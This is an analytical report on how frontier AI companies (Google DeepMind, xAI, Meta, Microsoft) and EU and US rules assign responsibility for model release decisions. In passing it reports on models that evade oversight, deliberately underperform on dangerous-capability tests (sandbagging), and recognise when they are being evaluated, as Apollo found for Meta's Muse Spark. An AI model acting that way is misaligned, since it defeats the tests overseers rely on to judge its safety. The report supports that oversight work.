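A group called the Launch Review forum approves the release of each new model at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Google's Gemini models. At Anthropic, by contrast, two officials approve the assessment of catastrophic risk, and at OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate decides after hearing from a committee. In describing the forum, Google does not say who its members are, who chairs it or how it settles disagreements. Other reviewers examine the products that Google makes with each model.

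### Who tests and who ships

Google DeepMind trains Gemini and tests it for dangerous abilities, while other parts of Google build it into Search, the Chrome browser and services for business customers. The two sides overlap. In October 2024 Google moved the team behind the Gemini app, its main chatbot, into Google DeepMind, so the research unit also runs a consumer product. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who signed the launch announcements for Google's autumn 2026 models, is both a senior vice-president of Google DeepMind and Google's chief AI architect, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*.

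Google reviews models and products separately. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes a Launch Review forum for models, and central expert reviews and specialised forums for the many products that use those models. Product reviews matter because some safeguards exist only in the product, so a review of the model alone cannot cover them. For example, when Google let Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome, it added a second AI model that vetoes actions the user did not intend, and it required a person to confirm purchases, social media posts and the use of passwords.

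The weak point is the handover from model review to product review. For example, the Launch Review forum might approve a model that fell just short of being useful to a novice trying to make a biological weapon, and a product group might then give that model a tool for finding laboratory suppliers. Google's rules can trigger new capability tests for a new version of a model, but they have no separate trigger for a new product built on an unchanged model. Google tries to address this by testing models in advance with the kinds of tools that people are likely to add later. If the testers did not think of this tool, the product reviewers would have to recognise a biological risk that the earlier assessment of the model had ruled out.

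### An unnamed "governance function"

Those rules are in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 on 17 April. It is built around Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI that speeds up or automates AI research. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One of these concerns models that understand their situation and can evade oversight well enough that they might undermine human control. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not define "severe" by a number of deaths or an amount of damage.

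Before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations. Each critical level has an alert threshold set slightly below it. If a model crosses the alert threshold for biology, specialists work out how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but it can also include raising the alert threshold if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant. Raising the threshold is reasonable when a test has proved too easy, but someone eager to launch would also have a motive to raise it, and version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework does not assign approval of the plan to anyone.

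If the model reaches the critical level itself, staff must write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. Google may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the argument. The same unnamed function can let a small group of trusted testers use a model before the full capability assessment. Once a model has reached the thresholds for automated research or evading oversight, the function also approves high-risk internal uses of it, such as building Google's own security systems. This review of internal uses goes further than version 2 of OpenAI's framework. But a test run may not count as a "use", so an incident like the attack on Hugging Face might still fall outside the review.

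The governance function has a lot of discretion. When it judges the risk of misuse, it may consider that a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Unlike Anthropic, Google does not require extra approval when a case depends heavily on that argument. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Probably no company can avoid such judgements at present, but they make it more important to know who is responsible for them.

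In the framework's three-sentence section on governance, Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and a procedure for escalating problems. Google does not list the responsibilities or say who holds them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new version overall but calls this section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

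### The councils

Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from February 2025, named three bodies that could review and approve a response plan: the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, both at Google DeepMind, and the company-wide Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Google published version 3.0 that September without a governance section. Google DeepMind (2025) presented it as including "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", but explicit determinations do not necessarily show outsiders who made them.

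Google DeepMind named the leaders of two councils in April 2025. Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice-president for responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

| Body | Known members or leaders | Remit | Decides or advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not named | Releases of frontier models | Decides |
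| Product launch reviews | Not named | Products that use the models | Unclear who gives final approval |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company | Long-term opportunities and risks of AGI | Advises management and the board |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Legg in April 2025 | Extreme risks from powerful AI | Could approve response plans under version 2.0, and reviewed how Google applied the framework |
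| Responsibility and Safety Council | Chaired by Ibrahim and King in April 2025 | Whether research and projects fit Google's AI principles | Could approve response plans under version 2.0 |
| Trust & Compliance Council | Not named | Google as a whole | Could approve response plans under version 2.0 |

Google mentions only the first three in its February 2026 description of its governance forums. The older councils may still meet, and one of them may be the "appropriate governance function" in some cases. The Launch Review forum is the more likely candidate because it approves model releases, but Google has not said that the two are the same.

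The AGI Futures Council has the most senior members of the councils and is the least involved in individual releases. Its topics include technical safety, scientific "moonshots" and how to spread the benefits of AI. It gives Alphabet's directors a regular occasion to hear about the risks of advanced AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the early frameworks expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. At Google, this oversight is still mostly advisory, and the council has no stated power to stop a launch, unlike the board committee at OpenAI.

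### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, a document that describes a model and summarises its safety tests. Critics regarded this as a broken promise. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights campaign group, told Fortune (2025) that leading companies had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023, and again in 2024 under a G7 code of conduct. Google had also signed the Seoul commitments on frontier AI, which included a pledge on public transparency.

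Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that the model card would follow when the model became generally available. Waiting made some sense, because an experimental model may change before its final release. But the public could already use the model, and labelling it experimental would not stop a novice from seeking dangerous help from it. It is also significant that the explanation for the missing safety document came from the head of product.

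Google published a short report on the model in mid-April, about three weeks after releasing it. Critics complained that the report contained little detail and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. They also wanted to know who else had tested the model. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK's AI Safety Institute, but a Google spokesperson did not answer when Fortune asked whether British or American government testers had evaluated this one. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google told Time that it had shared the model with the British institute, though only after the March release.

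Nobody outside Google could check whether the evaluations were thorough or whether the councils examined them carefully, and no council or named official publicly took responsibility for the delay. None of this shows that Google released a dangerous model.

Practice has improved since then. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate report on how it had tested the model against its critical levels. It gave the British institute early access and obtained assessments from outside firms, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. But full reports had not become routine by July 2026, when Google DeepMind's page on frontier safety still listed only the one for Gemini 3 Pro and otherwise relied on the summaries in its model cards.

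### Gemini 4 Argon from announcement to release

Google's next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, shows the newer practice. On 30 September 2026, Google announced that the model was "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). On 13 October, it made the model generally available to developers, companies, scientists and consumers, with a second post (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). A safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa 2026), appeared two hours later. Anca Dragan, one of its two signatories, has headed AI safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind.

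Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, runs to more than 90 pages and covers the model's abilities in each of the framework's subjects, attempts to bypass its safeguards, and tests by outsiders. Google also examined whether the model recognised biological tests as tests and deliberately did badly on them, which could make a dangerous model look safe. On automated research, it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI development, though models were automating some parts of the work with people still involved. If that is right, Argon had not reached the critical level for speeding up AI research, which requires a substantial acceleration compared with past rates.

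Under the process Google described in February, the Launch Review forum would have approved the release. Dragan and Popa signed the safety account and Kavukcuoglu signed the launch announcement, but signing a blog post does not by itself make them responsible for the decision. Google's description of the forum does not make clear whether any of them sits on it, or whether the head of safety research can refuse a release that the chief AI architect wants.

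The timing is still an improvement on 2025. Google can hardly write a report of that length in the two weeks between announcement and release unless most of the testing is already complete, so the forum probably had substantial evidence when it decided. A report published weeks after release would not support that conclusion. But publishing the report on the day of release gives outside experts no chance to object before the public can use the model.

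Google gave access to its next model in stages. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on 28 October what Google called its strongest model, with leading abilities in cybersecurity. According to TrustList, Google first offered it to selected people who defend computer systems, and planned to widen access gradually to trusted partners through its Fairwind Program. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release. With its safeguards off, Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, the hacking exercises from the Hugging Face incident.

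General access came 13 days later, on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Staged access gives a review forum an option between approving a full launch and blocking it, which makes it easier to be cautious. Its value depends on whether the forum reviews the model again before each stage, and on whether 13 days are long enough for the first users to find problems.

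### Independence and responsibility

Google's approach has good arguments in its favour. Like any review committee, its councils can bring several kinds of specialist to the same evidence, but they can also draw on departments that were reviewing launches long before Gemini existed. A compliance lawyer who works on dozens of products has less at stake in any one of them than a researcher who has spent a year training the model. Google also earns most of its money from advertising, so it can better afford to delay a model than a company that sells little besides its models.

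That last advantage is smaller than it looks. Because so many products use Gemini, delaying a model can disrupt plans in Search, Chrome and the cloud business at once, and senior people in each group can press for a release. The forum that approves models is also inside the unit that builds them, and because it makes decisions, it is part of management under the three lines model. It may be well informed, but nothing Google has published shows that it is independent. The AGI Futures Council includes directors from outside that unit, but it only gives advice.

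The effect on accountability is worse. If the novice succeeded using a Google product, the Launch Review forum could say that it had approved the model with different tools. The product reviewers could say that they had relied on the forum's assessment, and the people monitoring misuse could say that nobody had told them what to look for. Each answer might be true. Google's internal records may show exactly who was responsible, and an employee could perhaps find out, but the public could identify only the company. Anthropic's two signatories are not very independent either, but they could not give that kind of answer.

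A group can avoid diluting responsibility in this way by having a named chair who answers for its decisions, a rule for what happens when safety specialists object, and minutes that record who disagreed. The Launch Review forum may have all three, but the framework does not describe them. If they exist, Google could describe them without revealing anything useful to an attacker or a competitor, so omitting them is harder to justify than omitting details such as test questions.

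Google also assesses, at least once a year, whether the framework is still suitable and whether the company has followed it. The results go to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which are again unnamed. Version 3.1 does not require an outside audit, though Google has since signed the White House accord on AI, which involves one. An auditor would first have to establish which body is the governance function.

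## xAI, Meta and Microsoft: named risk owners and review within product groups

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, proposed putting one person in charge of each catastrophic risk. Meta moved its responsible-AI staff into product groups and has a separate review by senior leaders for its most advanced models. At Microsoft, a central office writes the rules, product groups apply them, and senior executives approve frontier models.

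### What xAI promised

xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which also answers posts on the social network X. It is now a subsidiary of SpaceX. Its legal name is SpaceXAI LLC, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) use a third name, but its safety documents still call it xAI.

In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft *Risk Management Framework*. The company wrote that it intended to appoint "risk owners", who would work to reduce the risks from Grok before they caused harm. It gave the example of one owner each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The draft focused on events that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

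This was a simple way to decide whom to hold responsible, and OpenAI adopted a similar division by subject more than a year later. But under the draft, the owners had no say in releases, and no one was responsible for risks that span two subjects. The draft also applied only to systems "not currently in development". xAI later disclosed that training of Grok 4 began in about September 2024, so the draft did not cover that model, which the company released in July 2025.

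xAI planned to update the draft within three months and took six. It then revised the framework twice more, and the role of the risk owners changed each time.

| Version | What risk owners do | Subjects listed for them | Telling the authorities about an imminent threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Reduce Grok's risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber, loss of control | xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement |
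| August 2025 | Reduce identified risks | None | xAI "may notify" law enforcement if it decides this is warranted |
| December 2025 | Reduce risks, watch for incidents, audit compliance | None | As in August |
| June 2026 | Reduce risks, watch for incidents | None | xAI sends incident reports when the law requires them |

In the August version, xAI (2025) replaced its stated intention to appoint risk owners with "we integrate the approach of designating risk owners". The new wording suggests that the company has appointed them, but it is harder to check than the original promise because readers no longer know how many owners to expect or what each is responsible for. xAI has not named an owner in any of the four versions, or described the owners' rank or whom they report to. The owners may well exist and be known to employees, but the public has no evidence of this.

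The December version had a more basic flaw, because xAI (2025) made the owners responsible both for reducing risks and for "periodic audits to enforce framework implementation". An owner who had neglected a biological safeguard would therefore have been responsible for the audit meant to detect that neglect.

### The current xAI framework

The xAI (2026) framework, in effect since 30 June 2026, removes this conflict. Risk owners no longer audit anything, and legal and compliance staff review whether the people managing risks follow the framework. This is closer to the three lines model, although legal and compliance reviews belong to the second line and xAI does not mention an independent internal audit. The governance section is two sentences long, and the passage on risk owners is now in the section on incident reporting.

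The new version adds harmful manipulation to the list of main risks and requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. xAI also commits to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Smaller evaluations may follow a model update or a serious incident.

But xAI does not identify who decides that a risk is acceptable. It says the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", and mentions no decision-maker other than the company itself. A risk owner could advise against a release and be overruled without anyone outside the company learning of the disagreement.

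The earlier versions also contained numbers that outsiders could use to judge a decision. In August 2025 xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry in an internal test. This limit was not very strict, because a low average rate may offer limited protection against a persistent user. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, although real attempts are not independent and one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon.

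The limit for dishonesty was much looser, allowing a model to lie in just under half the cases in a test that pressured it to. The June 2026 framework contains neither figure. It mentions "risk tiers" and safety margins but does not publish them. Replacing weak limits with stricter ones would be reasonable, but outsiders can no longer tell whether a risk owner enforced the limits.

### How many people work on safety at xAI

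A risk owner needs people to run the tests. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early 2026, that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, gave a similar figure in October 2026 at a New York City Council hearing, which the company attended only after a subpoena. He testified that three of the 200 technical employees had worked on safety training during his time there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. The two figures may not describe the same group, but under either one, three risk owners could hardly have had a full-time specialist each.

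The senior people who might have been risk owners also left. Siddiqui and colleagues wrote that a small group of leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, and that three of them announced their departures in early December 2025. One was Norman Mu, who had led the safety team while it produced the company's first risk framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led both research and safety, left in February 2026. Half of the founding team had left by then.

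A former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. That is an exaggeration, since xAI had filters for dangerous biology questions, designed with outside specialists. The company also began recruiting for safety jobs after a scandal over Grok's images in January 2026. At the October hearing, its government affairs manager mentioned a safety team that could investigate incidents, but the team's current size is not public.

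### Musk's case and the warnings about Grok

Musk responded to the departures by saying that safety teams are powerless, exist to reassure outsiders, and are unnecessary because safety is everyone's job. Mowshowitz reports this view in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* and considers the safety situation at xAI "quite bad". Musk has a point about power, since OpenAI's Preparedness team could not block a release, and a weak team can make a company look safer than it is. An engineer who feels responsible for a safeguard may also fix it sooner than one who expects another department to.

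However, this argument conflicts with xAI's own framework, which designates risk owners "to foster accountability". If everyone is responsible for safety, no particular person has to explain why a warning went unanswered.

Users pointed out that xAI's Grok was undressing women in photographs, and one such post in June 2025 received more than 27 million views. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. They also struggled to work out which xAI team to contact, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. xAI still built its image editor into X that December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. The company later restricted the tool. MadRobot's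 *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that a state lawsuit filed in December 2026 accuses the company of ignoring years of warnings.

Image abuse is a serious harm but not a catastrophic risk under xAI's framework, so it probably fell outside every risk owner's area. The case is still relevant because a warning about a cyberattack or a biological weapon might also start with staff at X, who would need to know whom to call. A published list of owners, or even an internal one that X's staff could find, would have solved this part of the problem with little effort.

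The case also weakens xAI's argument, made in an August 2025 document, that Grok's presence on X helped the company find and fix risks quickly because the public could watch the model at work. The public did find this problem, but xAI did not act on the warnings in time. And a novice seeking help with a pathogen would use a private chat, which no other user could see and report. xAI acknowledged in the same document that private use makes reports from third parties less effective.

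In June 2026 Kim sued xAI and SpaceX, claiming he was fired for raising safety concerns. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Ba, Kim's supervisor, ignored this and rejected the safety mechanisms Kim wanted. Ba allegedly dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. Weeks earlier, xAI had promised employees protection from retaliation if they reported breaches of its framework.

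These are allegations by someone seeking damages, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters. If they are true, the reporting line was a problem as well as the shortage of staff, because a manager who led both research and safety could overrule a safety specialist and also fire him. A risk owner in the same position would have needed a way to reach Musk or the board without going through Ba, and none of the four frameworks gives owners one.

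The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade and ranked it seventh, down from fourth, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

### How Meta reviews its products

Meta's risk review is easier to understand as two systems, one that reviews changes to products such as Facebook and Instagram and one that assesses the company's most capable AI models. Much of the criticism concerns the first.

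Meta had a Responsible AI team from 2019. In November 2023 The Information reported that the company had broken it up, moving most members to its generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the move would bring them closer to the development of its core products, and that they would continue to support responsible AI across the company.

Business Insider had reported earlier that year that the old team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could carry out its ideas. Inside a product group, its specialists could influence the code earlier, but they would work for managers whose main task was to ship the product. The team had mostly dealt with problems such as unfair treatment by algorithms, so dispersing it did not remove an established process for assessing catastrophic risk. Meta published its first framework for assessing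 such risk more than a year later.

In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had generally needed to approve a feature before its release. In the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision with a list of requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them.

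Meta responded that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new or complicated ones. This is a sensible way to handle thousands of minor updates, since a reviewer who must approve every layout change has less time for the dangerous ones. But internal documents seen by NPR showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. The questionnaire also relies on the product team to recognise the risks in its own work, which is a weakness of most first-line reviews.

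Human review can fail as well. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document permitted the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The case shows that several departments can approve an obvious error, so adding approvers does not necessarily make a review better. It was a failure of routine product review, however, and does not show how carefully Meta tests its models for help with weapons.

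### How Meta assesses its most advanced models

Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025. METR (2025) counted it among twelve such policies in a comparison the next month. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It started from specific catastrophic outcomes and worked backwards to the abilities an attacker would need.

A model reached the "critical" level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of these scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk in the planned form of release. Meta would then stop development. If a model gave significant help but was not enough by itself to make the attack possible, it was at the "high" level, and Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate".

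Suppose Meta's new model could guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen, but a competitor's model already could. Because of the word "uniquely", Meta could argue that its model had not reached the critical level. Google makes a similar allowance for competitors' models. Such allowances make sense for a single release, but they can let the whole industry lower its standards together.

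Under this framework, researchers inside and outside Meta contributed evidence, and "senior-level decision-makers" reviewed it. The release decision therefore rested with senior leaders, whom Meta did not name, rather than with the product team or an automated questionnaire.

In April 2026, Meta introduced a successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, with a model called Muse Spark. The new framework also covers loss of control. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-final version of the model and found that it recognised when it was being evaluated more often than any other model Apollo had observed. This could make the model look safer than it was. Meta investigated, found early evidence that this might affect a small share of its alignment tests, and concluded that it was not a reason to block the release.

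Meta deserves credit for letting an outside group, Apollo, examine its model before launch and for publishing an unwelcome result. But it attributed the decision to launch to the company as a whole, so the public does not know which leader weighed Apollo's finding or whether a safety specialist disagreed.

### Microsoft's central rules and local specialists

Microsoft set up its Office of Responsible AI in 2019. The office writes the company's Responsible AI Standard, a set of requirements for product teams, and specialists in the product groups help colleagues apply it. In 2024 Microsoft reported that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. Most of this work concerns ordinary harms, such as unfair or unreliable products.

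Product groups must also refer some projects to the central office, for example if a system could injure people, threaten human rights or affect someone's access to a job or a loan. These "sensitive uses" receive a closer review. The company argues that a team building medical software knows its users better than a central office can, and that common rules stop each group from inventing its own standard. The weakness of relying on referrals is that the central reviewers can examine only the projects that come to their attention.

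Microsoft has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its most capable models, published in February 2025. It tracks three capabilities: assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy. Staff first run general tests for early signs of dangerous ability. A model that shows such signs goes through a deeper assessment, which rates its risk as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft requires safeguards before deploying a model rated high or critical.

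The staff responsible then prepare a recommendation, in which they must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

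This explains why Stelling and colleagues found Microsoft's risk owners the clearest of the twelve companies'. In the novice example, an investigator would know which office to ask for the signed recommendation and the evidence behind it. An investigator could not learn this from xAI's framework. However, Microsoft identifies the officers by role, not by name, and they can delegate, so a more junior person may sign. The officers are also part of management, so they may share its interest in a launch. Microsoft partly compensates for this by placing the framework under its ordinary internal audit and board oversight.

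An older case shows how a product group can bypass such a process. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve releases of OpenAI's most powerful models by either company. In June 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used the model, but later acknowledged it. The tests were small, and nobody has linked them to serious harm. Microsoft has since written its frontier framework, which makes sign-off clearer, but this would help in a similar case only if the product group treated a limited trial as a deployment.

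Microsoft also cut some of the specialists who worked closely with its product teams. Its Ethics and Society team helped designers turn the central office's principles into product features. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, that Microsoft had moved most of them into product groups in October 2022, and that it had since laid off the remaining seven or so. In a recording of a meeting about the October change, an executive told staff that the company's top leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product groups and central office. Both accounts can be true, but the central office had lost the people who knew how to apply its rules to a design just as Microsoft was preparing its largest AI launches.

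Outside checks on the three companies may soon differ more. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta and SpaceX are among the six companies that agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of December 2026. Microsoft is not one of them, so for now it depends more on its own auditors to find out whether a product group has skipped the sign-off.

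## What laws and the White House accord require of a company's internal structure

No law in Europe, California or New York requires a frontier AI company to keep a dedicated team for catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to prescribing a structure, while California and New York mostly require companies to describe the structure they already have. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for an internal team to check that safety controls work, but the accord is voluntary.

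| Instrument | What structure it requires | Whether it requires a named person | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, but linked to the AI Act) | Four responsibilities that the company must assign, with a preferred way of assigning them | No public naming, but it prefers certain kinds of executive | Fines for breaking the Act itself, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
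| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | A published description of internal governance | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee | No | No legal penalty |

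### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models they offer in Europe. These risks include mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act does not specify who inside a company should do this work. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is more detailed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

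The eighth commitment in that chapter requires a company to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of its organisation. The code divides the work into four responsibilities.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it under the preferred arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising the whole process | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
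| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and watching the owners, including carrying out risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

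This preferred arrangement is close to the three lines model, with a supervisory body above the lines. Companies do not have to adopt it, but those that do can presume that they have met this part of the commitment. Others have to show that their own arrangements meet it.

On this point, reporting lines matter more under the code than whether the assessors work together. Risk owners spread across several teams could therefore satisfy it, as long as an executive outside research and products is responsible for the assessments. A dedicated team that reported to the head of research would fit less well, even if it had more staff and a clearer name.

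In OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation, Mia Glaese became vice-president of both research and safety. If she is also the executive responsible for support and monitoring, OpenAI cannot rely on the presumption, but it may have given that responsibility to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer. Anthropic would have the same problem if its Responsible Scaling Officer is still its chief science officer and also holds the monitoring role.

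The code also requires the company's management to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule would have been relevant to OpenAI's former Superalignment team, whose leader complained that it struggled to get computing power. But the code sets no minimum amounts, so a dispute would be about what is "appropriate" for the risks.

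Its wording on independence is weaker. Companies promise to promote a healthy risk culture, and one listed sign of this is that assessors have suitable incentives and enough independence to judge risks without bias. Other signs are freedom to challenge decisions and anonymous surveys of whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. Such a survey at OpenAI would be good evidence on three dismissed researchers' claim that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, if someone outside management saw the results.

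A company that ignored the code's commitment on responsibilities would lose a convenient way of showing that it complies with the Act, but the Commission could fine it only for breaching the Act itself. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. The Commission seems unlikely to fine a company just for defining responsibilities poorly. It seems more likely to ask for documents after a serious incident and find that nobody had been responsible for the risk.

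Companies that sign the code must give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework but may publish a summary instead. In its published framework, Google nearly repeats the code's wording on responsibilities without saying who holds them. The version it gives the AI Office may be more informative.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it. It must also explain how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model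 or use it extensively in-house.

A company can meet these duties by describing a dedicated team, a few risk owners or a committee. The law requires the company to explain its choice and then act as it described, but the company does not have to name anyone, separate assessors from developers or involve its board in releases.

Because a company must comply with what it publishes, each detail it gives about its internal structure is another commitment it might breach. Lawyers will therefore tend to prefer "we maintain internal governance practices" to "the head of biology signs every assessment". That may partly explain why the governance passages published by xAI, Google and OpenAI are so short, although xAI and Google were vague before the law took effect. However, the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a company cannot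 describe a review body that does not exist.

A company must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. These rules apply to the document, so a company could reorganise, for example by closing its safety team, without having to update the framework if it never described the old structure.

Only the state's attorney general can seek fines for breaches of the transparency duties. A one-million-dollar fine for a single violation is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that has to publish a framework, so it is unlikely to change a decision about a valuable model. Public embarrassment and the risk of a court case may matter more.

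The law's protection for staff depends more directly on how a company divides the work, because it covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

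Members of a dedicated team and a named risk owner would clearly qualify for this protection. An engineer in a product group who tests safeguards for part of the week might first have to prove that the testing was part of their job. Spreading responsibility could therefore leave some of the people who see evidence of risk with weaker protection, unless the company includes the duty in their job descriptions.

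Whether the Californian act protects a disclosure also depends on who receives it, and private organisations are not on its list of protected recipients. OpenAI accused its three dismissed researchers of sharing information with such an organisation. The act would probably not have covered such a disclosure even if its purpose was to report a danger, though other laws may apply. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* has sections on AI safety concerns, external reporting and retaliation, and urges staff to speak up about serious risks to health or safety.

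### New York

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have required a company to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that largely replaced its text with California's approach, in which a description of internal governance is enough.

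The remaining differences mostly concern enforcement. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York also sets up an office for frontier AI in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. It has no equivalent of California's protection for staff.

Neither deadline requires a particular structure, but 72 hours leaves little time to decide who should report. Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip sent to them. That incident was far too minor to count under these laws, but a company with the same gap between the people who run tests and the people who contact the authorities would struggle to report a serious incident within New York's deadline.

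### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, serves as the company's framework under Californian law and as the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. Its section on the "allocation of responsibility for risk management" shows how little a company may need to disclose about its internal structure.

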